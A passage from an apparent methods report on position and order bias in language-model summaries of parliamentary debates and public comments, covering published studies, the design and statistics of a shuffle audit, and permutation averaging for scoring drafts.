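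β₁ describes only the slope at the start of the curve, so a strongly negative value doesn't by itself show that a model favors early speakers overall. Phi-4 had the most negative β₁ in the earlier version, −3.521, but because its curve bends, its last speaker scored twice as high as its first.

The score levels also need careful interpretation. A score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of a speech survived. GPT-4.1's reported average of 0.25 is as high as the top of its fitted curve, so the curves are better for comparing positions within one model than for comparing models. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable either, because the debates and inputs differ.

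The regression's results are less certain than 1,242 speeches might suggest, for two reasons. First, all the speakers in a debate share one summary, so if the model skips a stretch of the debate, the scores of everyone who spoke in that stretch fall together. The equation has no term for the debate and so treats the speeches as independent, which tends to make the estimates look too precise. Second, the curve can bend only once, so if only the opening speaker did unusually well, the fit would spread that advantage over the next few speakers.

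Even so, position had a large effect compared with other factors in the study. It mattered more than the language of the speech, although speakers of less widely used languages also scored lower. With flat summaries, the smallest models left out so many people because of speaking order that the researchers could not measure differences between parties.

### Speaking order in a real debate

The curves come from debates in their original order, which is not random. European Parliament rules of procedure from March 2009, a decade before the first of these debates, show how such an order can arise. The rapporteur, who presents a committee's report, speaks first, and the European Commission and the Council normally follow. Leaders of political groups can ask for priority over other members. The president then tries to alternate between political views and languages. The Commission, the Council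 and the rapporteur may speak again to answer members.

A fair summary of such a debate might well give more space to the opening speeches, because the rapporteur explains the proposal and the group leaders state positions that later members repeat. If the Commission answers at the end, the closing speeches may also deserve more space than those in the middle.

Differences between models are harder to explain by the importance of the speeches, because every model summarized the same debates in each version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented the first speakers best, while Phi-4 represented the last speakers best. The opening speeches can't be both more and less important than the closing ones, so at least one of these models was responding to something besides importance. A hierarchical method, discussed later, also flattened the curves without changing the debates.

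Summary length may account for some of the differences. In the earlier version, GPT-4.1's flat summaries were 33% as long as their source material, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 24%, Phi-4's 16% and Mistral 7B's 11%. Shorter summaries have room for fewer speakers, so even if two models ranked the speeches the same way by importance, the one that wrote less would show a steeper curve.

These results are good evidence that flat debate summaries represent speakers unequally depending on when they spoke, and that the pattern varies by model. They are weaker evidence of how much of the inequality is caused by the speaking slot itself, because no speech appeared in more than one slot.

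### A thousand comments without a visible trend

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, first released in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions from US residents on ten public questions. For the order test, the researchers chose two of those questions and gathered another 1,000 opinions on each. One asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and the other how AI had changed people's lives.

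GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B each summarized the first 500 comments and then all 1,000. The prompt put every comment on its own line and asked for an overall summary, with percentages instead of counts. It did not ask the model to name or credit anyone.

A scoring model called DeliberationJudge then estimated how well the summary represented each comment's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers repeated the summarization, averaged the scores for each slot and plotted them in bins of 20 slots. The curves rose and fell with no consistent trend, and the researchers concluded that position was not a major source of bias in their setting.

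The paper's introduction lists order bias among the systematic biases that the study identifies, but the order analysis reports none. Anyone citing the study as evidence of order bias would be relying on a claim in the introduction that the paper's own data do not support.

### How small an effect could the test detect?

The paper describes repeated summaries but no reshuffling, so the comments apparently stayed in the same order each time. A bin can therefore score higher because its 20 comments express more common views.

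If individual scores typically vary by 0.1 around their average, the average of a 20-comment bin would vary by about 0.02 even with no position effect. On a chart, an effect of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from this variation, while a steady effect of 0.08 over a long stretch of the list would probably be visible. Averaging could also hide an advantage limited to the first two or three comments, because their bin would include 17 or 18 others.

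The researchers report no upward or downward trend. This does not rule out a "lost in the middle" effect, in which scores would fall and then rise. They would probably have noticed a deep U shape in the plots, but they report no test for a shallow one.

The lists allow a partial check that the paper does not report. Comment 490 is near the end of the list of 500 but near the middle of the list of 1,000, so comparing its scores in the two summaries would test the same text at different relative positions. The check is only partial because the 500 additional comments in the longer list also affect the summary.

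DeliberationJudge also adds uncertainty. It is a small language model that the researchers trained on ratings from people who had written an opinion and then judged how well a summary represented it. On held-out examples, its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48 overall and 0.47 for representativeness. General-purpose models had lower correlations. GPT-5, for example, reached 0.37 on representativeness after seeing five worked examples.

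A correlation of 0.48 means that the judge's scores account for roughly a quarter of the variation in human ratings. Only one person rated each example, so some of the remaining variation is human inconsistency, and the judge may be somewhat better than the figure suggests. Its random errors also matter less when scores are averaged over hundreds of comments. A more serious problem is that a model trained to minimize its errors tends to predict ratings near the average when the right rating is uncertain, which can shrink real differences between comments.

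On two questions outside its training topics, the judge's correlation for representativeness fell to 0.20. The order test used tariffs and AI, which were both training topics, so this drop does little to weaken its result. It would matter if a city used the same judge on comments about a topic outside its training, such as a bus lane.

The judge could detect some differences between groups. On tariffs, participants who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans received representativeness scores up to 0.08 lower than everyone else, depending on the summarizing model. On the AI question, the gap was about 0.02.

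These gaps are sizable on this scale, since the best and worst of the 18 models in the main benchmark differed by only 0.05 to 0.1 on representativeness. In a further analysis of all ten topics, opinions that software had flagged as unusual scored 0.036 lower on average, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by 0.001.

The random groups show that the measure has little noise when averaged over many models, topics and comments, but they do not show how noisy it is for a single bin of 20. The order test is therefore reasonable evidence against a position effect that is as large as the tariff gap and spans a long part of the list, but it could easily have missed one the size of the gap on AI.

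### Speech length

Speeches vary more in length than survey comments do, which may be one reason for the disagreement. A rapporteur who opens a debate with a long speech gives the model more text to use than a member who speaks for a minute near the end.

Cunningham and colleagues also had the models condense every speech under the same headings before summarizing the debate. If length caused the effect, this should have made the curves much flatter. Claude Sonnet 4's curve barely changed, with expected scores of about 0.44 for the first speaker, 0.20 at the midpoint and 0.21 for the last, so length explains little of it. GPT-5's curve did flatten, so length may account for much of its smaller effect.

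The condensed speeches have a uniform format but still differ in importance. A rapporteur's entry, for example, contains the central proposal, so this result does not show how much of Claude Sonnet 4's curve comes from the opening speakers' role.

### Credit for people and coverage of themes

The two measures score repeated points differently. Suppose John and Ringo both ask for loading bays, but the summary attributes the request only to John. In the parliamentary test, Ringo scores about zero. DeliberationJudge would compare Ringo's comment with the summary, find the request there and give him about the same score as John.

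The judge's training reinforces this difference. The raters had not written any of the comments being summarized, and they rated whether a summary represented a view like theirs. DeliberationJudge's scores therefore don't directly show whether the model used a particular submission.

An invented example shows how much a position effect can shrink as a result. A model uses each comment at either end of the list with a probability of 45% and each comment in the middle half with a probability of 15%, for an average of 30%. The chance that the summary uses one resident's own comment always differs by 30 percentage points between the two positions. But if m people make the same point, and the others are scattered through the list, the gap in the chance that the point appears is only

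(0.45 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.30)^(m − 1).

| People making the point | Point appears if the resident is at an end | Point appears if the resident is in the middle | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 15% | 30 |
| 2 | 62% | 41% | 21 |
| 5 | 87% | 80% | 7 |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 1 |

When ten people make the same point, whether it appears in the output hardly depends on where any one of their comments is in the list, although the model is as biased as before. This calculation assumes that the model picks comments independently. Real models do not, but the direction of the effect does not depend on this assumption.

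Repetition protects a point in this way only when the people making it are scattered through the file. If all five are in the middle, their point appears 56% of the time, compared with 95% if all five are at the ends. That 39-point gap is larger than the gap for a single resident. Listing a campaign's letters together can therefore remove the benefit of repetition.

Many comments in DeliberationBank probably repeated one another. In the main benchmark, average scores rose as the lists grew from 10 comments to about 100, then stayed level up to 300. If every comment had made a different point, a typical comment should have become less well represented as more comments had to share the space. The level scores are consistent with later comments mostly repeating earlier ones, though a judge that couldn't detect differences in representation could produce the same pattern.

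If this explanation is right, a position effect should be strongest among unusual comments, because few other comments make the same points. The researchers recorded which participants considered themselves in the minority and which slot each comment occupied, but they did not report scores by slot for those participants alone. An average over all comments could hide an effect that mainly affects these participants' comments.

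### Differences between models

The choice of models also explains part of the disagreement. GPT-5 showed only mild primacy in the debates, and GPT-5-mini showed no visible trend on the comments. These results are close enough to be compatible. The order test in the comment study did not include Claude Sonnet 4, whose curve in the debates was by far the steeper of the two larger models'.

A newer model can still show the problem. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by 55% from the first speaker to the midpoint, even with condensed speeches, compared with 36% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures come from different sets of debates, so they do not prove that the newer model was worse, but they show no sign of improvement. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, showed no trend on the comments, whereas the small open models in the parliamentary study did very badly in the middle of debates.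 The two order tests had no summarizing model in common, so the effect of the model cannot be separated from that of the task.

The most convincing explanation is that one study measured whether summaries credited people and the other measured whether they covered themes, though the choice of models may also have contributed. This is an inference because neither study applied both measures to the same summaries. To test it directly, researchers could attach invented names to independent comments, ask for a summary that credits the named people, and score each person by both measures with the comments in several orders.

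The comment study is more relevant to the bus-lane consultation if the city wants a paragraph about widely shared concerns that doesn't name who raised them. The parliamentary results are more relevant if the city publishes a digest that names organizations and reports what each one asked for.

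## How to design a shuffle audit

Order effects vary with the model, the task and the scoring method, so the city cannot predict from published results how its own system will treat its 300 comments. An outside auditor can find out with a shuffle audit, which runs the system on reordered copies of the same submissions and compares the outputs. The comparison is difficult because a language model writes different text on each run even when the order is unchanged, and because some common statistics, such as the gap between the best and worst positions, come out positive even when a system has no bias.

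### Four quantities to measure

1. The inclusion rate by slot is the share of runs in which the output contains the point made by whichever submission is in that slot. With 300 slots, an auditor would normally pool them into thirds or tenths of the list. Differences between these regions indicate position bias.
2. The variance across orders is how much an outcome changes from one order to another, after subtracting the model's own randomness. The outcome can be any number computed from the statement, such as the share of the traders' points it includes. This quantity can reveal order sensitivity even when no slot has an advantage.
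3. The group gap is one group's inclusion rate minus another's under a given order.
4. The worst order found is the tested order that gives the lowest score on a chosen outcome. It is only the worst of the sample, not of all possible orders.

The audit should keep the sign of the gap between groups. Olabisi and Agrawal's gap cannot fall below zero, so it does not show which group is ahead. If the statement includes 40% of commuters' points and 25% of traders' points when the commuters come first, but 30% and 35% when the traders come first, the signed gap (commuters minus traders) moves from +15 to −5. That 20-point change comes from the order. The average gap of +5 probably comes from the content, because each group has come first once.

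### Five ways to order the list

| Design | How to build it | What it measures best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffles | Draw each order at random | Variance across orders, inclusion by region | Rare but harmful orders, such as groups in blocks |
| Rotations | Move the first submission to the end, and repeat until each has been in every slot once | Inclusion rate by slot | Effects of neighbors, which stay almost the same |
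| Reversal | Run the list forward and backward | Primacy against recency | Anything about the middle |
| Group-first blocks | List each group together and change which comes first | Group gap | Effects within a mixed list |
| One marked submission | Move one distinctive comment through a fixed list | Effect of the slot on that comment | Whether other comments behave the same way |

A full set of rotations for the bus-lane consultation takes 300 orders. Moving the list 30 places at a time takes only ten, and still puts every submission in every tenth of the list once. To change which submissions appear next to each other, the auditor can shuffle the list and start a second set of rotations. *Hearing the Order* (2025) compared rotations with all possible orders of the answer options in multiple-choice tests of audio models, and found that using all orders estimated accuracy most reliably. Testing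 every order is feasible with four options but not with 300 submissions.

Reversing the list requires only two orders, the original and its reverse, but it cannot detect a "lost in the middle" effect because comments near the middle barely move. In a list of 300, the comment in slot 1 moves to slot 300, while the one in slot 150 moves only to slot 151.

Three groups can form six block orders. Olabisi and Agrawal used three, and whenever the White-aligned tweets weren't last, tweets in the same dialect followed them. Running all six separates the effect of a group's position from the effect of the group before it. The auditor should also reshuffle the comments within each block, or the same few people's comments will always come first in their group's block.

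The comment about November flooding is a good choice for the marked submission, because any mention of flooding in the model's output must come from it. Several marked comments of different lengths are better than one.

Some submissions make sense only in their original place. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) audited 18 models that accept both images and text. It had to exclude 52 of 70 items from one image dataset because the question or answers referred to an image by its position. A comment such as "I agree with the person above" causes the same problem. The auditor can remove it or keep it directly after the comment it answers.

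### Running the same order more than once

Two orders can produce different paragraphs even when order has no effect, because a model's output varies between runs of the same prompt. In open-ended writing tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed about 11% of the variance in originality, and 34% of the variance in the amount of output, to repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt. An auditor who runs each order only once would count this variation as an order effect.

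Paruchuri and colleagues handled this with a control. They gave each model six orders of the same material and counted an item as a flip if the answer changed at least once. For two Gemini models, they also ran one order six times and subtracted:

order excess = flip rate over six orders − flip rate over six runs of one order.

On a set of medical image questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 10% of items when the order varied and on 3% when the order was fixed, a difference of 7 points. Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer on 14% of items when the order varied and on 10% when it was fixed, so most of its changes would have occurred without any reordering.

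These tests ran at temperature 0, which makes the model choose the most likely next token each time. Outputs can still differ slightly because of the provider's hardware and software. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that temperature 0 hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. An auditor should therefore use the city's settings, even if they make the outputs noisier.

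### Separating order from chance

Let Y be the outcome of one run and π the order of the list. The law of total variance splits the variation in Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | π]) + E(Var[Y | π]).

E[Y | π] is the system's average outcome over unlimited runs with order π. The first term measures how much these averages differ between orders. The second measures how much runs of the same order differ from one another, averaged over orders. If the system is permutation invariant, the first term is zero.

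Suppose the auditor draws 20 random orders, runs each five times, and records the share of the traders' points in each paragraph. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Average the five runs of each order, take the variance of the 20 averages and multiply it by five. This is the mean square between orders, here 0.050.
2. Take the variance of the five runs within each order and average it over the 20 orders. This is the mean square within orders, here 0.020.
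3. Subtract the second from the first and divide by the number of repeats: (0.050 − 0.020) / 5 = 0.006.

The subtraction is necessary because averages of five runs differ by chance. Their variance here is 0.050 / 5 = 0.010. Randomness between runs accounts for 0.020 / 5 = 0.004 of that, and order accounts for the remaining 0.006. The total variance is 0.006 + 0.020 = 0.026, so 23% of it is due to order. The square root of 0.006 is 0.077, so a typical order raises or lowers the traders' share by about 8 percentage points.

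With one run per order, the auditor would see only the total of 0.026 and could not tell how much of it came from order. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how rewording a question affects accuracy using one run per version, so it treats its estimate of the variance due to wording as an upper bound.

If the outcomes are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval around the 23% estimate runs from about 6% to 48%. With only five orders, the same mean squares would not show a statistically significant order effect. The estimate can be negative when the true order variance is close to zero. An auditor who gets a negative value should report it with its interval, because dropping such results would make order effects look more common than they are.

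For a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to add orders than repeats. In this example, the overall average has a variance of 0.00050 with 20 orders and five runs each, but 0.00032 with 50 orders and two runs each. Repeats mainly serve to separate the two sources of variation, and a few are enough. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 coding problems and recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the variance components.

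### How many runs the audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a drop in inclusion from 30% at the ends of the list to 20% in the middle. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For inclusion rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of placements needed in each region is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

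With 0.30 and 0.20, this gives about 293 placements per region, where a placement is one submission in one slot in one run. To detect a drop from 30% to 25%, the auditor would need about 1,250 per region, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

The formula assumes independent placements. With one marked comment, each run gives one placement, so the test needs 293 runs with the comment near an end and 293 with it in the middle.

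Scoring every submission seems far cheaper, since each run places 100 of the 300 in each third of the list, and three runs would exceed 293. But those 100 share a summary. If the model happens to write a short paragraph or skip a stretch of the list, many of them lose out together. The required number grows by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of placements that share a summary and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 100 and a correlation of just 0.02, the factor is 2.98, and the audit needs about 870 placements per region, or nine runs. With a correlation of 0.05 it needs 18. Zhou and colleagues show what happens when analysts ignore such clustering. Treating five runs of each coding problem as independent made the confidence intervals for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should have been.

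An auditor can avoid estimating ρ by calculating one number per run, such as the inclusion rate for the first third of submissions minus the rate for the middle third. The auditor then averages the repeats of each order, treats each average as one observation, and calculates the margin of error from the spread between orders.

Comparing each submission with itself in other positions also makes position effects easier to detect, because some comments are much more likely to be mentioned than others wherever they appear. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with two models and 164 coding problems. An analyst who treated the models' scores as unrelated could detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated runs reduced the smallest detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points.

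### Gaps that appear without any bias

Chance widens the measured accuracy gap between a model's best and worst slots, and an auditor can calculate by how much. If a model is 70% accurate in every slot and the auditor tests it with 500 different questions in each of five slots, the standard error of each slot's accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. The highest of five such estimates exceeds the lowest by an average of 2.33 standard errors, so the expected gap is about 4.8 points even with no position bias.

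The gap expected by chance is smaller when the same 500 questions appear in every slot, because hard questions then lower all five scores equally. In Zhou and colleagues' coding tests, differences between problems accounted for about 74% of the variance for the median model. With that share, the expected gap falls to 2.4 points. GPT-5.2's average gap in the multilingual document test was about that size, at 2.2 points, so it may reflect little or no bias.

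With random shuffles, an auditor can measure the gap that chance alone would produce directly, without running the model again. If order has no effect, each summary could equally well have come from any order. The auditor therefore reassigns the summaries to the orders at random, keeping repeats of the same order together, and recalculates the gap. After 1,000 such reassignments, the real gap is evidence of bias only if it is larger than nearly all of the recalculated ones.

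### Average and worst-case measures

The worst order found has the same problem. In the example with 20 orders and five runs each, chance gives each order's average a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. Even if order had no effect, the lowest of the 20 averages would fall about 12 points below the overall average, and testing more orders tends to lower it further. Flip rates can also only rise as orders are added, because another order can reveal new flips but cannot undo old ones. Paruchuri and colleagues warn against comparing flip rates based on different numbers of orders.

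OrderProbe, a benchmark from January 2026, is an example of published measures of both the average and the worst case. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, took 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and scrambled each into its 23 other orders. Twelve models had to restore the expression and explain its meaning. If S₀ is the score for the explanation when the input is in its normal order and S_π the score under order π, the two measures are:

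- mean degradation rate = the average over all π of (S₀ − S_π) / S₀
- maximum degradation amount = the largest value of (S₀ − S_π) / S₀

Suppose a model's summary of the bus-lane comments scores 0.50 for coverage when the comments are in the original file order, and 0.45, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.25 in four other orders. Coverage falls by 10%, 20%, 0% and 50%, so the mean degradation is 20% and the maximum is 50%. A reader who saw only the mean would think the problem was moderate and miss that one order halved coverage.

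These measures need two changes for use in a consultation. The order of a spreadsheet is arbitrary, unlike that of an idiom, so the average result over all tested orders is a better baseline than the result from the original file. Kang and colleagues relied on deterministic decoding and took one output per order. An audit of a system with random outputs needs several runs per order, or the maximum will partly reflect random variation between runs.

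OrderProbe also illustrates how models can be consistent across orders and still perform poorly. The models' explanations were more consistent in Korean than in simplified Chinese (0.76 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they restored 6% of the Korean expressions, compared with 25% of the Chinese ones. They often gave the same generic explanation whatever the order. A stable summary may likewise leave out the same people every time, so the auditor should report inclusion rates alongside any measure of variation.

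Before reporting a worst order, the auditor should run it again and use only the new results. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) shows that reusing results can mislead. Two 7-billion-parameter models each ranked lists of 20 films or videos in eight orders. Du scored each list's instability on two orders and checked whether the score predicted instability on four. The correlation was between 0.60 and 0.72 when the four included the original two, but between −0.06 and 0.28 when all four were new. A consultation that looks stable in two orders may therefore be unstable in the next four.

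Du's instability score predicted how far a ranking would move when the system combined several orders, but not whether the ranking would improve. An audit should therefore report who gained and who lost, as well as how much the output changed.

### Scoring inclusion in free text

The auditor needs to decide, for each submission and each summary, whether the summary contains that person's point, whatever the wording.

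Summaries are easier to score if people list the points in each submission before the audit starts. One point might be "wants a crossing by the school", and forty template letters may share another. Scorers then mark each point as specific, vague or absent in every summary. If a summary mentions only "concerns about safety", they mark the crossing as vague. Auditors should calculate inclusion rates by slot mainly from points that only one or a few people made, because a widely shared point appears in many slots, which hides the effect of any one slot.

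Scoring 100 summaries against 300 submissions takes at least 30,000 decisions, so software will do most of it. The software should check one point at a time to avoid adding an order effect. Its errors can also make a real difference look smaller. Suppose it recognizes 80% of the points that are present and wrongly reports 10% of those that are absent. True inclusion rates of 30% and 20% then appear as 31% and 24%. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7, and the number of placements needed to detect it rises from 293 to about 640.

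The choice of scorer can also affect the result more than anything else in the audit. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark judged by three language models, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that general-purpose models agree only weakly with people about summaries. The auditor should have people score a random sample of the summaries without knowing the order of the submissions behind each one, use their scores to estimate the scoring software's error rates, and keep to the same version of the software throughout. If a second scorer changes the conclusion, the report should include both results.

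### Access and schedule

An auditor who has only the submissions and the published statement cannot run a shuffle audit. At minimum, the auditor must be able to submit reordered files to the same system and collect the results. The city should also supply:

- the file in the order the system used, with any group labels
- the full prompt, model version and settings
- the batch size and the rule for filling batches
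- any shuffling that the software does itself

The auditor can separate the effect of order from the effect of which comments are batched together by shuffling comments only within each batch.

Internal shuffling changes what the control measures. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes an experiment on consensus statements that used about 20 random orders of each small set of opinions. If a system shuffles submissions like this automatically, repeated runs of the same file already contain different orders, and the control's measure of ordinary randomness will include order effects. The auditor then needs to switch the shuffling off or record the order of every run.

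For the bus-lane consultation, with three groups of residents, a practical schedule takes about 200 runs:

1. Write down the outcomes, the orders and the smallest difference that would matter before running anything. Paruchuri and colleagues fixed their orders in advance and used the same ones for all 18 models.
2. Run a pilot of five random orders, three times each, to estimate the variance and the correlation within a summary. Increase the later numbers if necessary.
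3. Run 40 random orders, three times each.
4. Run the original file and its reverse ten times each, and the six block orders five times each.
5. Run the worst order found another 15 times, and report only those results for it.

The auditor should do the runs in steps 3 and 4 in mixed order. Providers can update a model without changing its name, and if all the block orders ran a week after the shuffles, an update could look like an effect of grouping. Paruchuri and colleagues kept their tests within three weeks and published the dates. The auditor should also make sure that repeated requests produce new text rather than a stored copy of the first answer, since stored copies would make the variation within orders look like zero.

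### Reporting that no effect was found

An audit may find no order effect because the system ignores order or because the audit was too small to detect one. A useful report gives the estimate, its confidence interval and the smallest effect the audit had an 80% chance of detecting. Zhou and colleagues do this when comparing two prompts, stating that their 99 problems were too few to reliably detect a difference below about 5 points.

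The city might report such a result as "Inclusion was 1 point higher at the ends of the list than in the middle (95% interval −4 to +6). The audit had an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference." If the city had decided beforehand that only differences above 10 points would matter, this interval excludes them. With a limit of 3 points, the audit would be inconclusive and the city would need to run more orders.

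A null result for slots does not rule out effects on the other quantities. Inclusion can be equal in every region while the variance across orders is large, as in the invented system where the order of two residents' comments determined whether the courier's point was included. The result also applies only to the tested model version, prompt and type of list, so the city would need to repeat the audit after changing the model or moving from 300 comments to 3,000.

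## Scoring drafts and averaging over several orders

If an audit shows that the order of the submissions changes the city's paragraph, the city can reduce the effect without replacing its model. It can remove lists from prompts that do not need them. Where a list is unavoidable, it can run the prompt with the list in several orders and combine the results. Combining is simple for scores and possible for rankings, but paragraphs cannot be averaged.

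### Scoring one draft at a time

Suppose a model has written 32 drafts of the bus-lane paragraph, and the city wants to know which one residents would accept. Like the Habermas Machine, the city's software can predict each resident's agreement with each draft in a separate prompt, here on a scale from 0 to 10. The results fill a table with a row for each of the 300 residents and a column for each draft. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls such a table a will matrix.

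Each prompt contains only one resident and one draft, so changing the order of the residents or drafts reorders the table's rows or columns but doesn't change the scores, apart from the model's ordinary randomness.

Order effects can return when software converts the scores into rankings. If the courier's predicted score is 7 for two drafts, many sorting programs keep them in file order, so the earlier draft always ranks higher. The city can avoid this by giving tied drafts the same rank or breaking ties at random.

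A prompt with one comment and one draft may still contain a list within the question. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, which score a single answer to a question. Each question had four answer options. In one format, the researchers labeled the options A to D and moved the correct one through all four positions. In the other, they wrote the options into a sentence, with the correct one first or last. They counted a model as right if it gave the correct answer the highest score. The table shows how much accuracy varied with position, in percentage points. The A–D columns give the standard deviation over the four positions, and the sentence columns give the gap between first and last.

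| Reward model | Math, A–D | General knowledge, A–D | Math, sentence | General knowledge, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favored the last option, while the other four favored the first option over the last. Skywork-Llama-8B led a public ranking of reward models at the time, but its accuracy on math questions differed by 24 points between the two ends of a sentence. Position hardly affected it on general knowledge questions.

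These questions have right answers, unlike those in a consultation, so the evidence is indirect, but it is still a reason to check how the city words its question. "Should the street have a bus lane, parking or loading bays?" lists three options, and a scorer that favors the first would give a higher score to every draft that supports the bus lane. Adding up the scores of 300 residents would not remove this bias, because all 300 prompts list the options in the same order. The city could ask about one option at a time, or vary the order of the options between residents.

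Scoring drafts separately also leaves a model's other preferences in place. In Fein and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. A model might predict fewer votes for a draft that admits uncertainty because of its tone, wherever the draft appears in the file.

### Ranking several drafts in one prompt

Some systems show the scorer all the drafts together. This takes fewer calls and lets the model compare drafts directly, but it reintroduces a list whose order can affect the scores. In *Habermolt* (2026), every participant has an AI agent that deliberates on their behalf. The agent writes an opinion from the participant's profile alone. It then drafts a consensus statement from a prompt containing everyone's opinions, and ranks the whole pool of candidate statements in one prompt. The order of the opinions can therefore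 affect the draft, and the order of the statements can affect the ranking.

One large test found little position bias when models choose from a list. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied how models react to the choices of others in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, and their control condition also tests for position bias. For each of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they created 1,440 agents with different ages, countries and musical tastes. Every agent received 48 song titles in a new random order and picked four songs whose lyrics it wanted to read.

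With no position bias, each slot would get about 120 picks per model, typically varying by about 10 by chance. The picks were close to uniform for most models. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, two of the weaker models, modestly preferred early slots. People showed a much stronger preference for early slots in the 2006 experiment that inspired the study, where they chose from 48 songs in a column. The comparison is loose because the people listened to different songs and could play as many as they liked.

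The result is reassuring about choices among short titles, but it does not cover rankings of 150-word drafts. Order could also change a model's choices without favoring any slot, and a uniform tally by slot cannot rule this out. Fein and colleagues found that the size of the bias can change greatly with the question's subject, even within one model.

People's preference for early items matters to the city as well, because residents may vote on drafts themselves. In Tessler and colleagues' study, participants ranked the Habermas Machine's statements themselves, before and after the revision. If every ballot lists the statements in the same order, the first statement may gain more from its position with human voters than it would with most of the models Hashemi and colleagues tested.

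For both people and models, the remedy is to give each voter the drafts in a separate random order, which requires no extra calls. If all 300 ballots list the drafts identically, a small advantage for slot 1 goes to the same draft 300 times and adds up in the count. With separate orders, each of the 32 drafts comes first on about nine ballots, usually between three and fifteen. Individual ballots remain biased, but the bias falls on different drafts and mostly cancels out. Hashemi and colleagues randomized the titles separately for each agent and note that a preference for early slots could then not systematically favor any song.

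Sorting the drafts by their earlier popularity can move the results further from what the agents would choose independently. In another condition, Hashemi and colleagues showed each agent how many recommendations every song already had. When they also sorted the songs by that number, recommendations departed further from the agents' independent choices in 12 of the 13 models. The prompt told the agents how the list was sorted, so the effect may come from that information as much as from the songs' positions. Either way, a city that runs a second round of voting should not list the drafts in order of their first-round results.

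### Averaging scores

Suppose a model scores two drafts in the same prompt. Draft A is worth 6.0 and draft B is worth 6.2, but the model adds 0.5 to whichever comes first.

| Order | Score of A | Score of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 6.5 | 6.2 | A |
| B first | 6.0 | 6.7 | B |
| Average | 6.25 | 6.45 | B |

Each order favors the draft at the top. The simplest form of permutation averaging scores the two drafts in both orders and averages each draft's scores. Each draft gets the top-position bonus once, so both averages are 0.25 too high and the true difference of 0.2 remains.

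With 32 drafts the city cannot run every order and has to take a sample. If a score has a standard deviation of σ from one random order to the next, the average over k independent random orders has a standard error of

σ / √k.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. The difference between the drafts' scores decides the winner, and the formula applies to that difference too. In the example, B is either 0.3 behind or 0.7 ahead, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. With five random orders, the standard error is 0.22, slightly more than the true difference, and A would still win 19% of the time. With 20 random orders, A would win about 2% of the time and tie another 4%.

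When comparing two drafts, A and B, sampling orders at random wastes runs because A may come first in four orders out of five. Two runs, one in each order, give the right answer every time. If a slot adds the same amount to every draft's score, averaging over a balanced set of orders, in which every draft occupies every slot equally often, removes the slot effect exactly. Rotations are the easiest balanced set to build.

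However, rotating the drafts does not balance how often each one comes right after another. For example, if A is worth 6.0 and C is worth 6.2, a third draft, B, might be so well written that whichever draft comes right after it loses 0.6. In the three rotations, ABC, BCA and CAB, C comes right after B twice and A never does, so C averages 5.8 and A wrongly scores above it with 6.0. Adding the other three orders, ACB, BAC and CBA, puts A and C right after B twice each. Both then lose 0.2 on average, and C leads A by the correct 0.2.

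Running every order is impossible for longer lists, but a small set of orders can still balance which drafts are next to each other. For four drafts, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each draft in every position once and directly after each of the others once. Such a set exists for any even number of drafts and needs only as many orders as drafts, so 32 drafts need 32 orders.

Averaging over several orders removes only bias that changes with the order. If the model undervalues the parent's request for a crossing in every slot, averaging doesn't correct that. Averaging also works less well when the effect of a slot depends on the draft. For example, if being in the middle of the list lowers the scores of long drafts more than those of short ones, the average over all slots still favors the short ones.

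### Combining rankings

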